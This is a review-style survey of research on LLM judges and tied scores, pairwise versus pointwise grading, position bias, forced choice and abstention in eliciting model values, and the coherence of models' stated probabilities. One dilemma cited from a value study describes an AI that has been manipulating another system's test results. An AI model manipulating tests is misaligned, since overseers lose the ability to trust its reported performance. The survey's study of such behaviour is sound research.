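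Software that picks the answer with the highest score has to choose at random when several answers tie for it. In this experiment, picking by score achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have. A developer might not have noticed, because the judge's scores had a respectable overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of that correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers in general. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

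A finer scale does not reduce ties if the judge model uses few of the available scores. When Wang, Zhang and Choi moved from a 9-point to a 99-point scale, the share of pairs in which GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both texts rose from 17% to 20%.

Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly and allowed it to declare a tie. In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 had earlier given both answers the same score, but the reference scores favoured one. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of those 3,662 pairs and was right in 78.5%. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the reference scores were close to 94.1% when they were far apart.

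It is less clear that the coarse scale hid the difference. Landesberg concluded that coarseness was not the full explanation because rounding the scores to 20 levels changed almost nothing. But the scores already had only about 20 levels, so rounding could hardly have had an effect. In a more informative test on 500 prompts, GPT-5 scored each answer five times and software averaged the scores. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking ties was evidently not enough, and the direct comparison seems to have added information.

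One possible reason is that the judge sees both answers at once, as people did when they valued two dictionaries side by side. To separate this effect from the form of the verdict, Wang, Zhang and Choi also asked for two scores in a single prompt. On MT-Bench, a set of pairs with human preferences, GPT-4o was right in 83.2% of pairs when it scored the answers separately, 86.8% when it scored them together and 85.9% when it chose between them. Seeing both answers therefore accounted for the whole gain from choosing. On RewardBench, the figures were 88.0%, 87.6% and 90.5%, so there the choice itself helped. A weak judge can do far worse when choosing. Prometheus 2 7B, a small model trained for grading, was right in 81.6% of the MT-Bench pairs when it scored the answers separately but only 33.4% when it chose without giving an explanation.

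The advantage of pairwise questions may not carry over to larger sets of answers. On 3,741 prompts for which Landesberg had some pairwise verdicts, using those verdicts to pick one of four answers achieved 51.3% of the possible improvement, while using scores achieved 20.7%. But in a test in which GPT-5 compared every pair, scores achieved 79.8% and pairwise verdicts 68.6%. This is weak evidence against pairwise questions, because the test covered only 40 prompts and GPT-5's scores did almost four times as well in it as in the main experiment.

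### Winners with almost no difference in score

A judge may also pick a winner when two answers are about equally good. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used 29 questions with two good answers each. Two small OpenAI models compared every pair 50 times and scored every answer 50 times. The answers averaged about 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On a typical question, one judge's average scores for the two answers differed by 0.19 points and the other's by 0.36, yet both judges regularly picked winners.

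These verdicts often changed when Yagubyan repeated the question. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.6%. It exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions for each judge and reached 56% on one. A rate above 50% is possible because the judges could declare a tie. On average, it took 11 verdicts to have a 95% chance that their majority matched the majority of all 50.

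The scores do not quite support Yagubyan's conclusion that pairwise questions amplify differences that do not exist. The statistical test compared all the first answers with all the second answers, so differences in opposite directions could cancel out. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so on a single question, chance alone would typically separate two averages of 50 scores by about 0.1 points. Gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 suggest that the judges' scores did distinguish some of the answers, if only slightly. On 8 questions for one judge and 10 for the other, the verdict never changed.

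Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. However, repeating a judgment at temperature 0 no longer shows how close the decision was. A second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

#### The order of the answers

Many verdicts depend on which answer comes first. Feng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge when the answers swapped places, but it still gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. For GPT-5-Chat the rates were 14.3% and 43.6%. This may be partly because judges apply different standards each time they compare answers. When a judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair, inconsistency between the two orders fell by 16.1%.

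A judge's confidence is little help in finding unreliable verdicts. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, swapping the order of two passages changed between 24% and 45% of verdicts, depending on the model. Among the verdicts that did not change, confidence was almost the same whether the judge was right or wrong.

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging removes much of the effect of position. If the analysis ignores position instead, a biased judge can look like one that is poor at telling answers apart by quality. *OSCAR* (2026) calls the strength of a judge's response to differences in quality its sensitivity. When the answers are close in quality, ignoring position multiplies the estimated sensitivity by about 1 − D², where D is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the rate at which it picks the second. A judge that picks the first 75% of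 the time and the second 25% has D = 0.5, so it looks about 25% less sensitive than it is. Ignoring position can also change the final ranking. On MT-Bench, an analysis that ignored position put claude-v1 first, while one that allowed for position put GPT-4 first, in agreement with human votes.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

The results from Landesberg and Yagubyan are consistent if the reliability of a verdict depends on how far apart the answers are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) develops this idea with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the hotel-choice formula with each text's strength replacing a room's utility. If the strengths differ by 0.2, the stronger text wins 55% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is barely surprising. If they differ by 3, the stronger text wins 95% of the time, about 20 times as often as the weaker one. Flips on close pairs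 are therefore expected even from a good judge, and they average out when software combines many comparisons, whereas flips on distant pairs suggest a real fault.

To test this, Brocai and Becker used texts that people had already ranked: 200 school reading passages, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 graded student essays. Six judges compared pairs of texts in both orders. The table gives their results for the reading passages. "Close" and "distant" are the quarters of pairs with the smallest and largest gaps in the human ratings, and the last column gives the rank correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one.

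| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, close pairs | Same verdict in both orders, distant pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on almost every close pair, always in favour of whichever text came first. Even so, its ranking was nearly as accurate as GPT-5.4 nano's, because its few consistent verdicts were mostly about distant pairs. Over both sets of texts, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs and 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. The weaker correlation could easily be chance, but with only twelve results, a moderate relationship would have been hard to detect. None of the judges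 produced a noticeable number of cycles without ties.

Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges with inconsistent verdicts also made more mistakes, with a correlation of 0.89 between inconsistency and error rates on RewardBench 2. But they counted errors on individual questions, while Brocai and Becker measured the accuracy of a whole ranking, where errors on close pairs matter little. Consistency on close pairs is therefore more important for choosing between two good drafts than for ranking 200 essays.

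A pairwise question is therefore most likely to reveal a real difference when two answers differ clearly in quality but get the same score on a coarse scale. When the answers are close in quality, a single verdict is weak evidence. In Landesberg's closest pairs, GPT-5 was right about twice as often as it was wrong. Asking several times in both orders and reporting the share of wins would distinguish a 55% preference from a 95% one.

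### Ranked lists

A ranked list lets the judge compare all the answers in one call instead of making a separate call for each pair. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) compared this format with pointwise scores in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. They collected answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and had GPT-5 mini, at high reasoning effort, rank each set of 22 without ties. Five other models scored the answers one at a time, and the researchers measured how well the order of the scores matched GPT-5 mini's list.

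| Scoring model | Written score, 1 to 10 | Score averaged over its distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.25 | No usable scores |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Phi-4 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Selene 1 70B | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. With 22 answers and ten possible scores, ties were unavoidable, which may explain why averaging over the distribution helped three of the models. For Qwen3 14B, however, averaging produced scores that correlated slightly negatively with the list.

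Even the best correlation was below 0.5, but the scores and ranked lists came from different models, so some of the disagreement may reflect different standards for a good answer. To isolate the effect of the format, an experimenter would need to get both the scores and the list from the same model. They would also need to shuffle the answers and repeat the request, since a single ranking of 22 answers doesn't show which adjacent answers the judge could barely separate.

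### Deciding which format is right

*PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five judges on 403 matched pairs of responses with known right answers. In each pair, one response makes appropriate use of what a chatbot knows about the user and the other does not. The judges scored the responses from 1 to 5 and also compared them directly. The right response got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs, and the scores tied in 35.9%. In direct comparisons, the judges picked the right response 89.0% of the time.

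Breaking the ties at random would make the scores right about 81% of the time, so the direct comparisons did detect some real differences. But they also picked the wrong response in 11% of pairs, while the scores put it ahead in only about 1%. Direct comparisons look better if someone has to choose an answer, but scores may be safer if ties can be left alone or passed to a person.

Without known answers, a preference that appears only in direct comparisons could reflect either a real difference in quality or a bias. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a model that judges speech gave louder versions of recordings the same average scores as the originals, but preferred the louder version in 59.1% of direct comparisons. The scores were too coarse to show this preference for loudness, which has little to do with the quality of what the speaker said.

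More comparisons would not necessarily expose such a bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves this for features of the answers themselves, such as length. Suppose a long answer beats a short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. The long answer may be better by 1, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add 1 for length. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so repeating the comparison cannot show which is right. In 48 sets of real judgments, every assumed strength of length bias fitted the data equally well. An experimenter can detect position bias, however, by changing the order of the answers while keeping the answers the same.

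Human judgments can serve as an outside standard, but they become less consistent on the same close pairs. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare some of the answers, with a different student seeing each order. The students' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones, both higher than the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human judgments also come in different formats. Teachers compared the reading passages in pairs, while the essays had scores from 1 to 6. People's choices and ratings can favour different options too, so a standard built from pairwise choices may favour judges that also make pairwise choices.

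## Forced choices, permitted abstention and long answers

A model that judges two essays equally good may be right, and grading software can usually record the tie. Researchers who study what models value have often not allowed ties. They ask a model to choose between two values, such as privacy and care, or between two actions in a story, and then rank the values by how often each one wins. Rankings from the direct choices between values often disagree with rankings from the stories. Part of the disagreement seems to come from how models choose when they have no preference but must pick one.

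### General questions and scenarios

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compiled 16 values from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. To get a stated ranking, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, presenting every pair in both orders and with five wordings. To get a ranking from the models' choices, they used 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but shutting down the other AI would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. A separate model labelled the values behind each action, so a choice to report the truth counted as a win for truthfulness and a loss for the values behind the other action. They used these wins and losses to give each value an Elo rating,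 as in chess.

The rank correlation between the model's ranking when asked in general and its ranking in the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models put privacy 14th when asked in general and first in the dilemmas. The negative signs could easily be due to chance, because two random orderings of 16 items have a correlation beyond ±0.5 about one time in twenty. But if a model's general answers described its choices well, the correlation should have been far above zero.

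Newer models' value judgments also shift between general and concrete questions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a standard questionnaire about ten values and then a set of concrete conflicts. Relative to the other values, benevolence and tradition scored higher in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models. Conformity scored lower for nine of them, and fell by an average of about one point on a six-point scale. However, the questionnaire covers one value at a time, so a model can endorse them all, while a conflict requires it to favor one value over another.

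General questions also leave out how much of each value is at stake. A doctor who generally puts care above privacy can still refuse to disclose a patient's records when doing so would only spare a relative some mild worry. A gap between stated values and scenario choices is therefore a preference reversal only if the two questions call for the same judgment.

### One dilemma and its variants

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1 whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it answered yes. They then gave it a scenario in which it controls an autonomous car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits someone else. The model chose to swerve when doing so would hit one person, but not when it would hit two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal to swerve as a deviation from the principle the model had stated.

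But the model had never endorsed killing two people to save five. Anyone who thinks a sacrifice must save at least four more people than it kills would give all three answers. The model's explanation is harder to defend, because its objection to harming people who were not otherwise at risk applies just as much to a single bystander.

The study changed its prompts in six ways, and most of them altered the decision itself.

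| Change | Example | Is it still the same decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the stakes | One bystander becomes two | No, more people die if the car swerves |
| Uncertainty | Swerving has only a 50% chance of striking the two | No, the expected harm is halved |
| Role | The person who contributed less but wants an equal bonus is "you", not a colleague | No, the question is about someone else's motives |
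| Gender | Peter, who is choosing between two women, becomes Kate, who is choosing between two men | No, a different person is choosing |
| Other people's choices | Most players recently took the gamble over a sure $50 | The payoffs are the same, but the model has new information |
| Framing | "100 individuals are saved" becomes "200 individuals die" | Yes, if there are 300 patients |

Some of these changes can expose a bias, such as a stereotype about what women look for in a partner. But only the framing change tests description invariance, because both versions ask for the same choice between A and B. The share of answers that followed the stated principle differed between general and concrete prompts by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These averages mix all six kinds of change, so even a perfectly consistent model could show a difference well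 above zero.

An experimenter would test procedure invariance by keeping the same car and pedestrians and changing only the form of the answer. One prompt could ask for the largest number of bystanders the car may strike to save five people, and another could ask whether the car should swerve into two bystanders to save the five. A model that answers "three" to the first and "do not swerve" to the second has contradicted itself.

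These scenarios are also hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object to the label "revealed preference" for Gu and colleagues' results because the models faced no consequences. In their own experiments, twenty models had to carry out whichever task they picked.

### Letting models stay neutral

Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their averages because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts required a choice. It took sides in the concrete scenarios. Forcing a model to choose hides this kind of neutrality.

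In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answer options matter by repeating Chiu and colleagues' comparison on 24 models. In the forced version, a model had to pick one of two values or actions. In the expanded version, it could also answer that the two were equal, or that it depended or it could not decide. Every model ran at temperature 0, and the rankings used only answers that picked one of the two.

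The table shows how well the stated ranking matched the ranking from scenarios. The last column is the rank correlation between this agreement and capability, across the 16 models with a published capability score. It is positive if the two rankings tend to agree better in more capable models.

| Neutral answers allowed | Match between the two rankings | Correlation of match with capability |
|---|---|---|
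| Never | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 |
| For stated values only | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| For stated values and scenarios | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Only the 0.58 is statistically distinguishable from zero. When models could stay neutral about general values, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model. In the scenarios, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still usually picked an action, while variants of Mistral 3 8B almost always stayed neutral.

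#### What a forced choice does with indifference

Neutral answers can improve the match, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has a firm view about privacy in only five of its 15 pairings with other values, and favours privacy in four of them. If it may stay neutral in the other ten, privacy wins 80% of the decided comparisons and ranks near the top. If it has to answer all 15, something other than a firm view must settle those ten. It might be the order of the options or a habit of choosing the warmer-sounding word, and showing each pair in both orders averages out only the first. If privacy loses all ten, its win rate falls to 4 in 15, or 27%, and it ranks near the bottom, although the model's firm views are the same. A temperature of 0 makes this worse because it hides how slight a lean is.

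*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that models use irrelevant information to settle such choices. The researchers had five open models choose on behalf of an imaginary user, for example between a tangerine and a pewter phone case. They told the models that the user had no consistent colour preference, then changed an unrelated trait, such as whether the user liked risk. Depending on the model, this shifted the probability of choosing an option by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7% to 76.3% of test cases. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference, such as for muted colours, shifts this large occurred in at most 3.6% of cases.

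The models could usually report the statement of neutrality accurately when asked, so they hadn't simply missed it. In 1,237 of 1,240 cases, their choices shifted in the same direction as when the prompt left the user's preference unstated. A forced choice can therefore be highly repeatable even when the underlying preference is indifference. These were an imaginary user's preferences, though, and models may handle their own differently.

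#### Why the correlations need care

The extra options may not fully explain the better match. Mahajan and colleagues asked which value should take priority when two conflict, as they do in all the dilemmas, while some of Chiu and colleagues' questions asked only which value was more important. If the forced baseline kept the original wording, some of the improvement could come from the change in wording.

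The near-zero correlations are probably weak evidence about whether models act on their values. If a model stays neutral in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas, its ranking of 16 values rests on only 60 choices. Those choices also come from unusually lopsided dilemmas, perhaps ones where one action was plainly illegal. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, and they consider the correlation an unreliable summary when neutral answers are common.

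Discarding neutral answers also erases the difference between "equal" and "it depends". If a model regards two actions as exactly equal, a slight improvement to one should make the model choose it. A model that answers "it depends" may still decline to choose, because the missing details matter more than the slight improvement. A utility function can represent equality as a tie, but it cannot represent two options that are neither ranked nor tied. For a question as general as privacy versus care, "it depends" may well be the best answer.

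Abstention rates don't measure indifference alone, though, because models also differ in how readily they abstain. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), four models answered selection problems that included "none of the above" as an option. No model picked it when a valid option existed, but when there was no valid option, GPT-5.2 picked it 61% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 3%.

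Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking and instructing it always to follow the higher-ranked value. This helped a few small models modestly but lowered the correlation for many others, including the Claude models. To follow the instruction, a model has to work out which values each action serves, and its answers may differ from the labelling model's. A general priority also allows exceptions, so someone who usually puts honesty before kindness need not do so every time.

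### Values in long answers

People who ask a chatbot about a dilemma usually get several paragraphs. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested whether the values in long answers match those in short ones. They used small models from five families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen 2 and OLMo), before and after the alignment training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

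For the short answers, each model picked an action in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. The dataset links each action to several of 301 values. Nair and Wang scored the values with TrueSkill, a system for rating players in team games, because the values behind an action share the credit when a model picks it.

For the long answers, the model was asked for exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with its most preferred values first. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared. If honesty first appears in the second of ten arguments in one answer and the fourth of ten in another, its positions are 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3.

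Scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly, however many arguments the long answers contained. Alignment training raised the correlations modestly, though they remained low for Mistral and OLMo. Scores from five-argument answers also matched those from longer answers poorly, so length alone doesn't explain the mismatch. Scores from 10- and 20-argument answers agreed better with each other. Agreement between long formats was generally lower on 63 survey questions about contentious topics such as crime and automation.

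Noise accounts for some of this. When Nair and Wang drew ten long answers to each question, OLMo's value rankings varied a lot between draws. If two sets of long answers correlate at only 0.5, even a noise-free measure of the same values would be expected to correlate at no more than about 0.71 with either set.

The two scores also measure somewhat different things. The position score for a value averages only over the answers that mention it, so a value that a model seldom mentions but always puts first outranks one that it mentions in every answer but always puts second. A consistent model could get different rankings from the two methods for this reason alone.

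A long answer can also avoid the conflict. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026) poses dilemmas about Indonesian values. Without answer options, most models overwhelmingly gave answers that a grading model classed as "collaborating", often more than 75% of the time. GPT-5.4 was among the models that did this most. People's answers were spread more evenly over five styles, including competing and avoiding. If a model would normally try to satisfy both sides, a choice between A and B removes the answer it would have given.

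### What a forced choice can show

Forced answers can predict behaviour even in models that often refuse to give them. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models which of two entities they preferred, using 72 entities that could also receive donations. To get answers, they made the models begin with a statement of compliance and retried up to 100 times. The resulting rankings correlated at .91 to .92 with rankings the models gave directly, and at .94 to .98 with their choices when advising a user where to donate.

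Ren and colleagues' results show that agreement between forced answers could reflect a stable habit of breaking ties. The refusals are stronger evidence because the forced ranking predicted something the models did when they were free to decline. When Slama and colleagues stopped making the models begin with a statement of compliance, all five refused more often to give donation advice involving entities they had ranked low, with correlations of .57 to .83. However, controversy might explain both the rankings and the refusals if models rank controversial entities low and also avoid giving advice about them.

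A model can rank outcomes coherently in forced choices without working harder for the ones it ranks higher. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. A utility function fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4% of the others. The models then wrote essays, translations and other texts for a competition in which the winning entry would bring about an outcome they had ranked high or low. Blind judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the model to do well, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time.

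A forced choice is the right test for software that has to pick, such as a program that must send a donation somewhere. It shows which option the model picks when it must, but the model may have had only a slight preference, or none until the question required one. Experimenters can measure how reluctant a model is to choose by treating abstention as an option with its own penalty. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, do this for medical diagnoses by estimating the penalty a model implicitly assigns to deferring, relative to the penalty for a false alarm. With moral dilemmas, an experimenter could attach a small penalty to neutral answers and raise it until the model picks a side.

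## Whether stated probabilities fit together

A model that favours privacy in one format and care in another may still be consistent, because the two questions often call for different judgments. Inconsistency is easier to identify in stated probabilities. The chances that a bridge will and won't open by June must add up to 100%, so a model that puts them at 70% and 50% has contradicted itself.

### Dutch books and arbitrage profit

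We can measure such a contradiction by treating each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. With the probabilities above, a buyer would pay 70 cents for a ticket on the bridge opening and 50 cents for one on it not opening. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer spends $1.20 to get $1 back. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

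In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that stated probabilities for a finite set of events fit a single probability distribution exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a combination of bets that wins in every outcome. The result assumes that the person stating the probabilities will both buy and sell bets at the corresponding prices. If the prices come from one distribution, every combination of bets has an average profit of zero under that distribution, so none can win in every outcome. The converse is harder to prove. If no distribution fits the prices, some combination of bets always wins.

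Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this result to measure incoherence. Suppose a trader stakes b_i on event i, which has a stated probability of p_i. A negative stake is a bet against the event. If outcome j occurs, the trader's profit is the sum over all events of

b_i × (M_ij − p_i),

where M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The stakes, ignoring their signs, can add up to at most 1. The arbitrage profit is the largest profit the trader can guarantee in every outcome, and it is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

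In one worked example, a model gave probabilities for a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. It stated a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The probabilities for the two parts add up to only 0.7833. A trader can buy a third of a ticket on each part for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the whole range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the range, one of the trader's tickets pays exactly what the trader owes on the ticket sold. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. In both cases the trader keeps the difference in price, about 0.011.

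The same number measures how far the answers are from being coherent. Raising the probability of each part by 0.011 and lowering that of the whole by 0.011 would make them coherent, and no smaller adjustment would. In general, the arbitrage profit is the smallest d such that changing each probability by at most d can make the set coherent.

### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. The boundaries −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, such as "below −1" and "not below −1". They asked each question in a separate call, so the model could not see the other questions or its answers to them. The study covered 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) and collected 365,100 answers across all variations.

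Average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, at least one of Mistral's 14 answers would therefore have to change by about 20 percentage points for them all to fit together, compared with 0.2 points for GPT-OSS. Rounding can't explain even GPT-OSS's profit, because it could produce at most 0.00005.

Accuracy hardly varied, with Brier scores ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The range is probably narrow because past returns barely help predict the next day, so a very good forecaster can't do much better than a mediocre one. The more coherent models were generally also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

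Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt, using only GPT-OSS-120B, which they had picked because it seemed unusually coherent.

| Change | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add counts of past returns in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count them itself, then apply judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
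| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two events that are neither opposites nor nested | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant note | Usually higher, by up to about ten times |

Averaging helped little because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, which left little noise to remove.

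The irrelevant notes came from an imaginary person requesting the forecast. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" raised the profit. The profit rose most when the requester mentioned feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut feeling could easily cause contradictions, because the same 70% appears in the prompt for every question and may raise the probabilities the model gives to both an event and its opposite.

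Profit also rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Part of the increase was automatic, since adding events can only raise it. But when Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of events fixed, profit was still higher for sets of events where some of the probabilities had to add up to another.

### Simple sums and hidden causes

Early tests used simpler rules. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) combined models' stated probabilities in ways that should always give zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), and found that they did not. They argued that the errors resembled those predicted by the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. In this theory, people imagine a few cases and combine them with a prior expectation, which pulls their answers towards the middle of the scale. Paleka and colleagues (2025) extended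 such checks to forecasts of real events and used arbitrage to measure the violations.

Some later models pass the simplest checks. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, cite a comparison with people in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode off did less well in the paper's own experiment. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, one sentence might support another, contradict it or do neither.

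The probabilities a model gives to "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1. Jev's sums were off by an average of 0.064, about five times what its variation between runs would produce. Qwen's sums were off by 0.122 using its stated probabilities and by 0.293 using the word probabilities of its "yes" and "no" answers. Based on those word probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

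Jev's probabilities for the three labels, which should total 1, added up to 1.14 on average. People make a similar error, which support theory predicts. Jev seems to overrate statements that name a single label. Moving every answer 28% of the way to 50% would also produce a total of 1.14, and the probabilities of "X" and "not X" would still add up to 1. But it would lower the average probability of "not X" from 67% to 62%, and Jev's average was about 67%.

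*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven newer models on a harder rule, the law of total probability. Suppose a prompt gives the track record of a news source that is either careful or careless. A model assigns a 70% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that the source's report is true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance that it is true if the source is careless. The report should then have a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% chance of being true. If the model answers 85% when asked directly in a separate call, its answers are incoherent.

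Potash measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. The gap between 85% and 78% is 0.47. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap remained after accounting for variation between the wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Clearly above zero? |
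|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | Yes |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | Yes |

The last column shows the persistent gap, which can exceed the average gap because it gives extra weight to large gaps. DeepSeek's looks high because the model was almost exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly fell on either side of consistency as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would help it more.

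The models passed simple checks almost everywhere, and their average gaps were close to zero on synthetic problems that supplied every number and needed only a calculation. But DeepSeek's persistent gap was 0.36 over all the questions that stated every probability, which included some about chains of claims. Turning phrases such as "usually" into numbers was not the main difficulty, since Gemini's average gap was only 0.075 and Haiku's 0.110 on fault-diagnosis problems described only in words. Their gaps rose to 0.64 and 0.80 on claims that depended on a chain of other claims, also described in words. Longer reasoning did not go with smaller gaps. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while Grok, Gemini and GLM used between 4,400 and 7,200.

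### Separate conversations and shared ones

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about future events, either in separate conversations or one after another in the same conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. They used ten scenarios to test each of three rules. An event and its opposite must add up to 1, a harder threshold cannot be more likely than an easier one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these answers in separate conversations:

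| Event | Answer | Related event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028 | 50% | Someone other than a Democrat wins it | 55% |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | 35% | China does neither | 88% |
| Russia holds 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends | 60% | Russia holds 75% or more | 80% |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan kills 1,000 people or more before 2027 | 3% | The death toll reaches four figures | 10% |

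In separate conversations, more than half the scenarios produced a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. In a shared conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. It also fell for Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode.

The rate for separate conversations overstates the problem, because Filbry and colleagues counted any difference, however small, as a violation. They also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a model whose answers wavered between 50% and 52% would often fail. Potash also asked each question in a separate call, and the two best models' direct answers differed from the implied ones by less than 2 percentage points on average. Many of those pairs would count as violations under Filbry and colleagues' standard. Not all of Filbry and colleagues' descriptions were equivalent. In one pair,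 courts would "block" restrictions on postal voting in one description and "strike down" the restrictions in the other, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

A model can also give coherent probabilities within a conversation without having a stable estimate. If it has just put the chance of a blockade at 35%, it only has to subtract from 100% to give the chance of no blockade. If asked about no blockade first, the same model might answer 88% and then put the chance of a blockade at 12%. Both conversations would be coherent, but their estimates would conflict. To find out whether a model has one estimate or forms a new one based on its first answer, an experimenter would need to vary the order of the questions and compare conversations.

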